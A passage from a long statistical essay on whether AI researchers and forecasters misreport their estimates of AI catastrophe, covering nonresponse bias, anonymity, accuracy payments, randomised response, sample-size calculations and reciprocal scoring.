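| AI Impacts: loss-of-control wording and main wording | 19.4% and 16.2% | 3.2 points | 5% |
| 2021 survey: with and without five MIRI respondents | 40% and 35% | 5 points | 8% |
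| AI Impacts: main wording and five-outcome question | 16.2% and 9% | 7.2 points | 12% |
| 2021 survey and the survey of 75 people | 40% and 23% | 17 points | 28% |
| Harvard audience and AI Impacts main wording | 50.5% and 16.2% | 34.3 points | 57% |

Changing a few words in the AI Impacts question therefore shifted the mean as much as one respondent in twenty exaggerating by 60 points would have. The last two rows don't measure selection alone, because wording and the passage of time also affect them. Still, it is much more plausible that worried people chose to attend at Harvard than that 57% of the audience lied.

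### The 85% who didn't answer

AI Impacts invited authors instead of choosing institutions or recruiting volunteers at a lecture, but 85% of those it could reach did not take part. This nonresponse could cause far more error than any plausible amount of misreporting.

Suppose 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is close to the survey's actual results. Those people make up 6% of everyone invited. The true share among researchers is 6% if none of the non-respondents would have given such a high answer, and 91% if all of them would have. The answers can't narrow that range, so any tighter estimate depends on an assumption about who replies.

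A simple assumption is that worried researchers are k times as likely to answer as the rest. If the reported share is s, then

true share = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

If 40% of respondents are worried, and worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share of worried researchers is 0.4/(0.4 + 3 × 0.6), or about 18%. If they were twice as likely to answer, it is 25%, and if they were 1.5 times as likely, it is 31%. Selection can also make the surveyed share too low. If worried researchers were only two-thirds as likely to answer, the true share would be 50%.

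A threefold difference in response rates looks too large for this survey. With an overall response rate of 15%, it would mean that 33% of the worried researchers answered and only 11% of the others. The invitation didn't mention risk, so most recipients had little to tell them the survey covered it when they decided whether to respond. The differences AI Impacts could measure were smaller. People in industry responded at 61% of the overall rate, and people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, but industry and academic respondents had the same median, 5%. People who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond than average, but their median was 10%, so including more of them would have raised the pooled estimate.

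The median is more sensitive to selective response than the threefold example suggests. On the five-outcome question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. If people with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to answer as people who would have given less, their true share is only half, and any stronger selection would put the median below 5%. AI Impacts found differences in response rates at least that large between some demographic groups, though nobody has shown that opinion about risk affects participation that much.

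AI Impacts' strongest reply uses the respondents who said they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines little or very little thought. Their median on the direct extinction questions was also 5%. Someone who can hardly remember thinking about the subject is unlikely to have joined a survey in order to sound the alarm, so enthusiasts can't have created the headline median by turning up in large numbers. People who had thought a lot or a great deal had a median of 9%. (Grace and colleagues also state that 71% of this more thoughtful group put extremely bad outcomes above 10%, but they report the group's median for those outcomes as 5%. Both can't be right.)

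That reply deals better with an excess of worried respondents than with a shortage of sceptics. A researcher who declines to take part because he considers talk of extinction harmful has probably thought about the subject a good deal, so his absence wouldn't affect the results for respondents who have thought little about it.

Critics have also objected to the 15% response rate, and one pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for rates above 60%. AI Impacts answers that surveys with invitation lists this long typically get about 10%. This is a fair defence of the organisers' effort, but a survey with a typical response rate can still have a biased sample.

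### Protest and indifference

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support alarming conclusions.

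Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't take part either, but her reason was that she generally ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people who get less email, and the low response rate among highly cited researchers fits that. Her silence could bias the result if busy people have different beliefs, but she wasn't trying to influence anyone.

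A refusal is strategic if the person would have answered had they expected the results to influence nobody. Dietterich's worry about alarming conclusions suggests that his refusal was strategic, although he might also turn down a survey he thought badly designed even if its results would influence nobody. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part, had similar objections but answered, so the sample includes at least one sceptic of this kind.

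Refusing to take part is a mistake for a researcher who wants to lower the published number. If she would have answered 1%, her absence leaves the mean and median higher than her answer would have. A boycott makes sense only if she hopes to discredit the survey or prevent its publication, or if she objects to lending it her name.

On the five-outcome question, about 420 more answers below 5% would have brought the median below 5%, so a fairly small boycott by sceptics could have changed the headline result. AI Impacts reports that roughly 15% of people who looked at the questions, or about 490 people, left without answering any. Nearly all of them would have to be sceptics for their departure to explain the median. That seems unlikely, because extinction first appeared on the third page and many had probably left by then. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so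 the extinction questions don't seem to have made many people quit.

These figures don't count people who recognised the survey and never opened it. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people who wanted to explain why they weren't taking part. Twelve of the tens of thousands invited used it, and two of those said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as support for slowing AI down. AI Impacts says that, on this evidence, protest might account for about 10% of non-respondents, but it considers this unlikely and thinks the effect would be small anyway.

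The 10% is probably too high, since people with a grievance are more likely to click a link and explain it. Still, 10% of the 2023 non-respondents is nearly 1,600 people, more than half as many as took the survey. If they would all have answered below 5% on the five-outcome question, including them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 37%, and the share giving at least 10% from 38% to 24%. Their refusals would not add to the contamination share.

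## Whether misreporting can be detected statistically

A survey organiser who suspects that some answers are false usually has only the answers to go on, and they aren't enough. Each answer combines what the respondent believes with how far she shades it, and the organiser sees only the result. The ten invented answers used earlier to compare pooling rules ranged from 0.1% to 80%, with two people at 5%. They could come from ten honest people who disagree, or from ten people who all believe 5%, eight of whom are lying. Both explanations fit the ten numbers equally well, so no calculation on those numbers can favour either. A bigger sample would only show the spread of reported answers more precisely.

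Misreporting cannot be detected from a histogram of answers alone, because some distribution of sincere beliefs fits any histogram. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A cluster of answers at 50% may come from people who mean "no idea", clusters at 5% and 10% from rounding, and a long tail of high answers from a minority who find the arguments for catastrophe convincing.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A survey that mixes experts who know the subject with those who don't will therefore produce a wide spread of answers even if everyone is honest. But we would expect the same correlation if AI safety researchers were exaggerating.

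Sincere disagreement can also persist after long discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought sceptics and worried forecasters together to find out why they disagreed. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and the near-term questions they thought most relevant would have narrowed the gap by only about one point. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including major population decline and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. A sceptic shading numbers to reassure the public would probably not have given an answer as high as 30%, so this is weak evidence that the sceptics reported their real beliefs.

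Economists face the same problem with much better data. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected quarterly predictions about the American economy since 1968, and the outcomes are known within months. Broer and Kohlhas find in *Forecaster Misbehavior* that individual forecasts of GDP and inflation react too strongly to new information. They suggest that forecasters may be strategically trying to stand out from one another, or may be sincere but overconfident. Even with decades of scored forecasts, economists have to choose between models of what forecasters want.

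An organiser needs a second set of answers, or some other behaviour to compare the answers with, to learn anything about misreporting. She also needs an assumption about what honest people would have done in that comparison.

### Near questions and distant ones

A forecaster who exaggerates about next year may soon be embarrassed, but she doesn't face that risk with a forecast about 2100. If she misreports only where nobody can check her answers, her short-range forecasts should look ordinary and her long-range ones extreme.

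Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found this pattern in the 2022 XPT tournament. The strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. They also overestimated other people's long-range AI-risk forecasts.

Karger and colleagues suggest an explanation for this other than exaggeration: people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are less likely to get embarrassing feedback. Someone who reads mostly the arguments for catastrophe, because no result is coming to correct her, will come to believe that the probability is high. Her estimate may be badly wrong, perhaps because of the missing feedback, but she is still reporting what she believes.

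The mistake about other people's forecasts also fits sincere belief better than lying. People commonly overestimate how much others agree with them. A proponent who privately believed 10% but reported 40% would know her number was inflated, and would have no obvious reason to expect similar numbers from everyone else. This isn't conclusive, since she might expect others to inflate too, or might raise her prediction of their answers to make her own look less odd. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower risk estimates. This may be partly arithmetic, because if most of a group gives low estimates, members who assume that everyone agrees with them will be roughly right when their own estimates are low and far off when they are high.

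A more basic problem with comparing near and distant forecasts is that an honest person can be calm about one and alarmed about the other. Suppose a researcher gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030 and 30% by 2100. Her implied risk per year jumps about twentyfold after 2030. The jump is unremarkable if she thinks the dangerous systems don't exist yet, though it would look suspicious for a danger that is equally likely in any year, such as an asteroid strike.

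Researchers can now check some of the short-range forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain.

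Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the outcomes of three language model tests and of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
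| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave much higher probabilities of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did, and were less surprised by AI's progress. If the experts tended to exaggerate what AI would do, it didn't make them overestimate its progress here. But a forecaster who is right about fast progress can still be wrong about catastrophe.

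The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. This counts against the idea that high estimates come from people who are generally bad at forecasting, or low ones from people who are generally good at it. It can't show that the high estimates were honest, because a respondent who lies only when nobody can check would have answered the resolved questions honestly and been as accurate as anyone else.

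Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 provides a similar check on a different group, 421 people who mostly gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two AI benchmarks, 7 points too high on a test of fixing software, and 20 points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. People who inflated every AI forecast would not have underestimated revenue by nearly half. Here too, though, the forecasters knew that the answers would come out within a year.

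More of the XPT questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the participants answered them. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Forecasts over intermediate periods could help a little with the identification problem. If forecasts grow steadily more extreme as the time horizon lengthens, that is consistent with fading feedback or a sincere view about when the danger arrives. A sudden jump at the point where organisers stop scoring would be harder to explain without misreporting, particularly if the jump moved when they changed the cutoff.

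### Anonymous and named answers

Fear of seeming strange should matter less when answers are anonymous. If people deflate their estimates out of this fear, anonymous estimates should be higher than named ones.

That prediction came up in the EA Forum discussion of the MIRI researcher's 2021 survey. Participants suggested that people might understate their estimates in public, and also that unusually optimistic people might be more willing to publish one. Either would make estimates in the anonymous surveys higher than the public ones.

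Three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures, which counted against the deflation theory. The theory could still be right if the new survey was unusually high by chance and the public estimates were unusually low because of fear, but one participant thought this was starting to look like an after-the-fact explanation. A defender of the theory replied that one of the three surveys was too old to count and that another had asked machine learning researchers, who reason differently. That left one survey as counterevidence, and the defender couldn't find its results.

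The discussion also produced an explanation that points the other way. Respondents may have known that the organiser of the new survey put a high probability on catastrophe, and some may have wanted to agree. Hiding their names from the public doesn't rule this out, because they may still have thought about the organiser reading their answers.

None of this evidence is experimental, and the surveys asked different people different questions in different years. Finding no gap is therefore no better evidence that people don't deflate their probabilities than finding one would have been that they do.

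Economists have both named and anonymous forecasts to study. The Wall Street Journal's survey of economists can be used to identify who gave each forecast, and *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues, 2023) matched the forecasters to voter registrations and political donations. Relative to Republican forecasters, Democratic forecasters predicted GDP growth 0.4 percentage points higher when the president was a Democrat than when the president was a Republican. Professional forecasts followed party affiliation even though errors become obvious within a year or so.

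The partisan gap in growth forecasts doesn't show whether the forecasters believed what they reported. An economist who thinks tax cuts drive growth will sincerely expect faster growth under a president who cuts taxes. The same line of research found no partisan gap in the professionals' inflation forecasts. Someone who only wanted to make a president look good would have reason to distort both growth and inflation forecasts, so the lack of a gap for inflation is weak evidence that the forecasters sincerely differed on economic theory.

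The Survey of Professional Forecasters, by contrast, keeps its respondents anonymous, as *Surveys of Professionals* notes. Gemmi and Valchev find signs of strategic reporting there despite this. Individual forecasters overreact to private information and underreact to public information. A forecaster trying to stand out would do this, since relying on public information would bring her forecast closer to everyone else's. Overconfidence about all news wouldn't explain the underreaction to public information. The most useful part of their evidence is a comparison with forecasts made without strategic incentives, where they report that the pattern is absent.

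They conclude that the survey overstates how much forecasters disagree. *Biased surveys*, a set of slides on the same work, estimates that honest beliefs are between 30% and 100% less dispersed than the forecasts people submit, where 100% would mean that forecasters don't disagree at all. A similar correction to AI surveys would be large, but the method needs many rounds of forecasts and known outcomes, and the AI surveys have neither for catastrophe. One possible reason people would report strategically in an anonymous survey is that they submit the same numbers that they or their employers publish under their own names.

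A gap between named and anonymous answers would also be hard to interpret. A named forecaster may stay close to the consensus to avoid being wrong alone, or depart from it in the hope of being the only one who was right. She may also think harder. *Wanted*, a post on the blog Bet On It, quotes an argument that economists who go on the record usually take more care because they expect to be challenged, and that those who step forward aren't a random sample of economists. If named estimates of AI catastrophe were lower than anonymous ones, the reason could be that named forecasters were more timid or that they were more careful.

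Organisers could remove the selection problem by recruiting everyone first and then telling a random half that their names will appear beside their answers. They would have to count the people who then quit. The experiment would still detect only misreporting that depends on whether respondents are identified. A respondent who wants to raise the published mean has the same reason to exaggerate whether or not she is named, and anonymity may make it easier for her.

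### Paying a random half for accuracy

Political scientists have tested whether people believe their own survey answers by paying some of them for correct answers. If Democrats and Republicans disagree less when they are paid to be correct, some of the original disagreement probably didn't reflect what they believed.

In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked national samples of Americans factual questions about the economy in 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president. A random group earned $1 per correct answer in the earlier study and $2 in the later one. Prior and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of errors that favored the respondent's party minus the percentage that did the opposite. Bias was 11.5 points without payment and 6.1 points with it. The 5.4-point reduction had a standard error of 2.6, so its true size could be much smaller or larger.

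In the 2008 study, another group received no money but read an appeal explaining that the questions had right and wrong answers and asking people to be as accurate as they could. The appeal reduced bias about as much as payment did. Bias was 3.4 points in the appeal group and 3.8 in the paid group, compared with 9.9 in that year's control group.

Politically knowledgeable people were the most biased when nothing encouraged accuracy, and they responded most to payments and appeals for accuracy. This suggests that knowing a subject well does not stop people from giving the answer that suits their views, which matters for surveys of experts. The effect of the payments and appeals fell by about half when the questions named President Bush, although chance could explain the difference.

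Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran a similar test but also paid participants for answering "don't know". If only correct answers are paid, someone who has no idea whether the deficit rose may still give the answer that suits her party, since she would otherwise be guessing. Paying her to admit ignorance helps separate such answers from beliefs. Prior and colleagues describe the two studies' findings as broadly consistent.

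These experiments concern facts that people could look up, while p(doom) is a forecast. *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026) is a closer parallel. Americans predicted inflation a year ahead, once before the 2024 presidential election and again after the inauguration. Some respondents received a fixed $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10, depending on how close their predictions were to actual inflation.

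Without the accuracy payments, inflation forecasts depended on which party held the presidency. When the presidency changed parties, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7% to 11.6%, and Republicans' fell from 6.0% to minus 2.1%. Payment reduced the gap between the parties' distributions of forecasts by about 70%. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the disagreement to cheap talk and the rest to motivated belief, which was strongest among people pessimistic about the economy.

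They may be right about cheap talk, but payment also gives people a reason to think harder, besides making false answers costly. Someone who types 12% because prices feel out of control, but would have said 3% after a minute's thought, hasn't concealed a belief of 3%. The payments also reduced disagreement within each party, as one would expect if people were taking more care. Prior and colleagues allow for this in their own experiments, counting biased guesses made on the spot alongside knowingly false answers. The drop in bias after payment is therefore a rough upper limit on how much deliberate misreporting the payment removed.

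The test here that would reveal most about strategic reports is for AI Impacts to pay a random half of its respondents for accuracy and compare the two halves. It can't do this because the payment in each of these experiments depended on a known answer, which questions about AI catastrophe don't yet have. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes." An organiser could pay for accuracy on AI questions that resolve in a year, but this would reveal only whether people shade their answers to those questions. Paying people for predicting other people's forecasts avoids the wait but creates other problems.

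The appeal looks easier to copy because it involves no payments, although its text also promised respondents a summary of how many questions they had answered correctly. No organiser could keep that promise for questions about human extinction. An organiser could still ask a random half of respondents to report exactly what they believe, whatever they think the public ought to hear. A difference between the two groups' answers would suggest that some respondents had been misreporting. Finding no difference wouldn't rule that out, because strategic respondents might have ignored the request.

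### Hiding each person's answer

Survey researchers have ways to ask about drug use or prejudice without learning what any individual did or thinks. They could apply the same methods to AI risk, provided they replace the question asking for a probability with a yes-or-no statement such as "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction."

In a list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.4, about 50% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 40% agree when asked directly, roughly a tenth of the sample may be hiding their view.

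Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, uses chance as cover. In one common version, each respondent privately rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a 1 answers "yes", anyone who rolls a 6 answers "no", and everyone else tells the truth. If π is the true share who agree, the expected share of "yes" answers is

λ = 1/6 + (2/3)π.

If 45% of respondents say "yes", the estimate of π is (0.45 − 0.167)/0.667, or 42.5%. A single "yes" doesn't prove what the respondent's true answer is, since the die may have produced it.

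Both methods protect privacy by adding noise, which makes misreporting harder to detect. Suppose 660 people answer directly and another 660 use the die. If about half of them agree with the statement, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 10 percentage points between the true and directly stated shares. A list experiment with 660 people in each of its two groups would have the same chance of detecting a gap of about 16 points, assuming the counts have a standard deviation of one. Either method could reveal misreporting from widespread embarrassment but would probably miss it if only a few percent of respondents shaded their answers.

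More seriously, both methods assume that people lie because they fear exposure. That fits a researcher who says 5% to seem sensible, but a campaigner who wants the published share to rise can still add one to her count or say "yes" whatever the die shows, and the privacy that protects honest respondents also hides her lie. The main surveys of AI risk have asked their questions directly, so there are no results from either method to compare with theirs.

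### Coherence and conduct

A respondent who deliberately misreports one probability has to make her related answers match it, so an organiser might look for answers that don't fit together. Suppose a respondent gives a 30% chance of AI catastrophe this century. Asked about the steps, she gives an 80% chance that AI will become powerful enough to cause one, a 25% chance that such AI will try to take control, and a 20% chance that it will succeed if it tries. Those multiply to 4%, which is 26 points below her overall estimate. If these steps are the only route to catastrophe she has in mind, her answers are inconsistent.

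She might have inflated the total because newspapers print that number. She might also have forgotten to include misuse by governments in the steps, or found each step less likely when she looked at it alone. Honest people are often incoherent on this subject, as AI Impacts' respondents were about loss of control. An organiser who treated incoherence as a sign of lying would wrongly accuse many people who simply find small probabilities difficult. The test would also miss a careful liar, who could choose probabilities for the steps that multiply to 30%.

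Testing whether forecasts are coherent over time has a similar limitation. Honest forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise, because if they expected to be more worried next year, they should be more worried now. Asking a panel the same question repeatedly could therefore reveal people whose estimates drift predictably. But someone who believes 10%, then 12%, then 9%, and adds 20 points each time makes the same revisions as someone who reports those beliefs honestly.

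Behavior seems harder to fake than a reported probability. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog doubted that members of the public believe the probabilities they give, arguing that the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a 1-in-9 chance of extinction. The argument has some merit, since people who thought they had an 11% chance of dying in a disaster that governments might prevent would presumably talk about it more than they do.

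The gap between what people say and what they do doesn't have to be strategic, though. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* notes that people make up many survey answers on the spot. Someone who first thinks about extinction while answering a questionnaire had no earlier belief to act on or misreport.

For people who have thought about the risk, behavior is limited evidence of the probability they believe. Someone who expects a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next thirty years still has up to an 80% chance of needing a pension, so she should keep saving. She may also want children, keep her job and repair the roof. Most of her life would look the same if she believed the chance was 2%, and only a belief close to certainty would obviously change it.

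Choices about AI itself have too many possible explanations to show what probability someone believes, though they ought to be more revealing than other choices. A researcher who works at an AI company while giving a 30% chance of catastrophe might be exaggerating, or she might believe that the company will build the technology with or without her and that she can make it safer. Someone who leaves the same job might have left out of fear or for a better offer. An organiser would need to know what each person values and what they think their actions can achieve before inferring a probability from their choice.

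### What a sample of 1,321 could reveal

Suppose somebody did find a treatment that discouraged misreporting without affecting honest people. It would still need a large sample. The main version of AI Impacts' 2023 question had 1,321 answers with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Splitting a sample of that size gives two groups of about 660, one asked in the usual way and the other given the treatment. The standard error of the difference between their means is

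23 × √(2/660) ≈ 1.27 points.

A difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.5 points here, for a test at the usual 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of finding it.

If 5% of respondents inflate their estimates by 60 points, they raise the mean by 3 points, which is below that threshold. A treatment that stopped all of them would produce a significant result about 66% of the time. Real treatments are weaker. Payment removed roughly half the bias in Prior and colleagues' experiments and 70% of the partisan gap in Rholes and Wabitsch's. At those rates, the means would differ by 1.5 or 2.1 points, and the test would detect the difference only 22% or 38% of the time.

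To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of 1.5 points, the organisers would need about 3,700 people in each group, or 7,400 in total. The whole 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. Small expert panels are far too small for this comparison. If the XPT's 29 AI experts had answers as spread out as those of AI Impacts' respondents and were split in half, the difference would have to be at least 24 points for the organisers to have the same chance of finding it.

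Comparing the share of very high answers is also a better way to look for inflation than comparing means. Suppose 8% of the untreated group report a probability of 80% or more, and 5% of the sample do so only because they inflate their answers. A treatment that stopped all the inflation would cut the share from 8% to 3%, and a test with 660 people per group would detect that drop about 98% of the time. If the treatment stopped only half of the inflators, the test would detect the drop about 44% of the time. The organisers would have to choose the cutoff before seeing the data, because anyone who tries enough cutoffs will eventually find a difference by chance.

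Quiet deflation would be much harder to detect. If 3% of respondents believe 10% but write 5%, they lower the mean by 0.15 points, which no realistic survey could detect. They also lower the share giving at least 10% by 3 points, and even a perfect treatment would detect that drop only about one time in five. In the 2023 survey, underreporting of that size could have halved the published median. Inflators and deflators can also cancel out in the mean. If 5% of people add 60 points and 10% subtract 30, the treated and untreated groups will have the same mean however well the treatment works.

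### When the test accuses honest people

These experiments compare groups, so even a clear result wouldn't show which respondents misreported. An organiser who wants to remove false answers needs a test that works on individuals, such as a check for incoherent probabilities or for a large jump between near-term and long-term forecasts.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 respondents misreport, and a test flags 80% of them but also flags 10% of honest respondents. It would flag 40 of the 50 misreporters and 95 of the 950 honest respondents, so only about 30% of the 135 people flagged would have misreported.

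The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4% for half of those flagged to have misreported, and to below 0.5% for nine in ten. A test of probabilities about human extinction seems unlikely to reach that standard, because honest answers change so much with the wording of a question.

Deleting the flagged answers does not always make the mean more accurate. Suppose the honest respondents have a mean of 13%, and the 50 misreporters all believe 30% but say 90%. The mean of everyone's beliefs is 13.9%, but the mean of their answers is 16.9%. Suppose also that the 95 honest people who are wrongly flagged have a mean of 45%, because the test tends to flag high answers. Deleting everyone flagged then lowers the mean to 10.4%, so it goes from 3 points too high to 3.5 points too low.

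The organiser could keep all the answers and use the number of flags to estimate the contamination share, ε. With the error rates above, the expected share of people flagged is

0.8ε + 0.1(1 − ε) = 0.1 + 0.7ε,

so if 13.5% are flagged, ε is 5%. But if the test really flags 13% of honest people instead of 10%, the same 13.5% implies that fewer than 1% of respondents misreported. To measure the false-alarm rate, she would need a group of people whose honesty about AI risk she had already established in some other way.

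Requiring two tests to agree would help if their mistakes were unrelated. In that case, if each test had the original error rates, 77% of the people flagged by both would be misreporting. But the mistakes are probably related. A researcher who sincerely believes there is an 80% chance of catastrophe after 2035, and almost none before, could fail the comparison of near and distant forecasts, and could also fail the conduct test if she still pays into a pension.

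## Paying for honest answers when the event cannot be scored

An organiser cannot pay forecasters in time for being right about AI catastrophe, but can pay them for correctly predicting what other forecasters say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for doing this. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two separate teams, and asks both teams the same question. Each forecaster tries to predict the other team's median and receives a prize that shrinks with the square of the gap between the prediction and that median.

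Suppose the question is the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100, and Team B's median is 4%. A member of Team A who wrote 5% missed by one point and gets nearly the full prize. A member who wrote 30% missed by 26 points, so her squared gap is 676 times as large. The organiser can pay everyone the next day instead of waiting until 2100.

Forecasters might respond by guessing the most obvious number. Karger and colleagues illustrate this problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. They win the same amount whether they match at zero or at 500 million. But if Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, they can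 win only by doing it too.

The argument holds only if everyone who does the work reaches the same answer, which is doubtful for AI risk. The XPT's forecasters spent months on the subject, and the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

### The 2021 experiment

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues put ten questions to 1,284 people from the online platform Prolific and 17 superforecasters. The questions would resolve at the end of the month, and their topics included COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned the Prolific participants to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for forecasts close to the real outcomes, and another for forecasts close to the superforecasters'. The third entered a prize draw in which accuracy made no difference.

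| Group | People | Median standardised error | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy incentive | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
| Ordinary scoring, against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring, against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 |

Lower values are better, and zero is the average error of the group with no accuracy incentive. That group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raise its average. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two scoring methods, but not the advantage both had over no scoring. Participants also gave a range for each forecast. On a measure that used the whole range, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61).

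The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but much weaker evidence about strategic reports, because the participants had no agenda to promote. Few people want the public to believe a particular forecast of next month's oil price. The questions also had answers that could be checked later, and the organisers had promised the superforecasters prizes for matching the real outcomes, so the number everyone else was trying to predict was tied to the truth.

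In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 such payment schemes, Lehmann (2024) notes that the experiment therefore didn't test two groups predicting each other. Participants probably assumed that superforecasters knew more than they did, which gave them an unusually strong reason to look for the right answer. Karger and colleagues did have two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predict each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but the exercise could show only agreement, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies that governments didn't adopt.

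### Four ways to cheat

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not "knave-proof" and list four ways forecasters might depart from their honest best guess.

Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who thinks the other team is biased does best by copying the bias. The proposed remedy is to recruit only people with good records, so that predicting a biased answer loses money. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record reveals little about skill with very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never reports less than 1%. If the two answer different questions, telling them apart with 95% confidence takes roughly 100 million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule. (By my arithmetic, about 100,000 would do if both answered the same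 questions, which is still far more than anyone answers.) A panel of excellent forecasters could therefore all overstate tiny risks, and reciprocal scoring would pay them to keep doing so.

Forecasters may also ignore information they think the other team lacks. Lehmann gives the example of a game that pays two people for labelling a picture identically. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx". Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, which seems more realistic for an unpublished result at an AI company, that rises to about 60%.

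Laziness is another worry, so Karger and colleagues would recruit people who value their reputation with teammates, require everyone to contribute visibly to the team's discussion, and have outside judges reward the best explanations.

Finally, a forecaster could contact a friend on the other team and agree on what probability to report. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues propose making teams anonymous, monitoring how people reason, and using more than two teams. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, questions whether these measures would stop a dedicated cheater, but adds that most tournaments get by even though cheating is possible.

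People may not need to communicate to coordinate on false reports. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a simple game that paid them according to how their reports compared with other players'. They soon settled on false reports that paid better than the truth, and were less honest than people paid a flat fee. This was unusually easy in the game because the possible earnings were displayed and honest reporting took no effort.

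The list covers four kinds of cheat who all want the prize, but it leaves out people who would give up some of it to move the published number.

### Adding a wish to persuade

In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, a forecaster cares about being close to the truth, being close to the other forecasters, and saving effort. The derivation below is my own extension and does not come from their paper. It leaves out effort and adds a wish to push the number up:

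utility = −a(f − t)² − b(f − F)² + kf.

Here f is her forecast, t is the probability she believes, and F is the panel's average. The weight a is how much she cares about being right, b is the size of the prize for matching the panel, and k is how much she wants to push the number up. (For a deflator, k is negative.) Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives her best forecast:

f = (at + bF + k/2)/(a + b).

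If k is zero, this is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the panel to say, as in Karger and colleagues' model. (Their printed formula omits the division by a + b.)

Now suppose everyone on the panel has the same k. F is then the average of forecasts that all follow this formula, so (a + b)F = at + bF + k/2, where t is now the panel's average belief. The bF terms cancel, leaving

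F = t + k/(2a).

The panel's average is too high by k/(2a) however large a prize b the organiser pays, because each forecaster expects the others to exaggerate and the prize rewards her for matching them.

The result is different if the comparison panel is unbiased. The table is for a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% and would report 20% without a prize. The prize is in multiples of a, which measures how much she cares about being right.

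| Prize (b/a) | Everyone believes 10% and shares her motive | Comparison panel honestly says 10% | Comparison panel honestly says 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| 9 | 20% | 11% | 3.8% |
| 99 | 20% | 10.1% | 2.2% |

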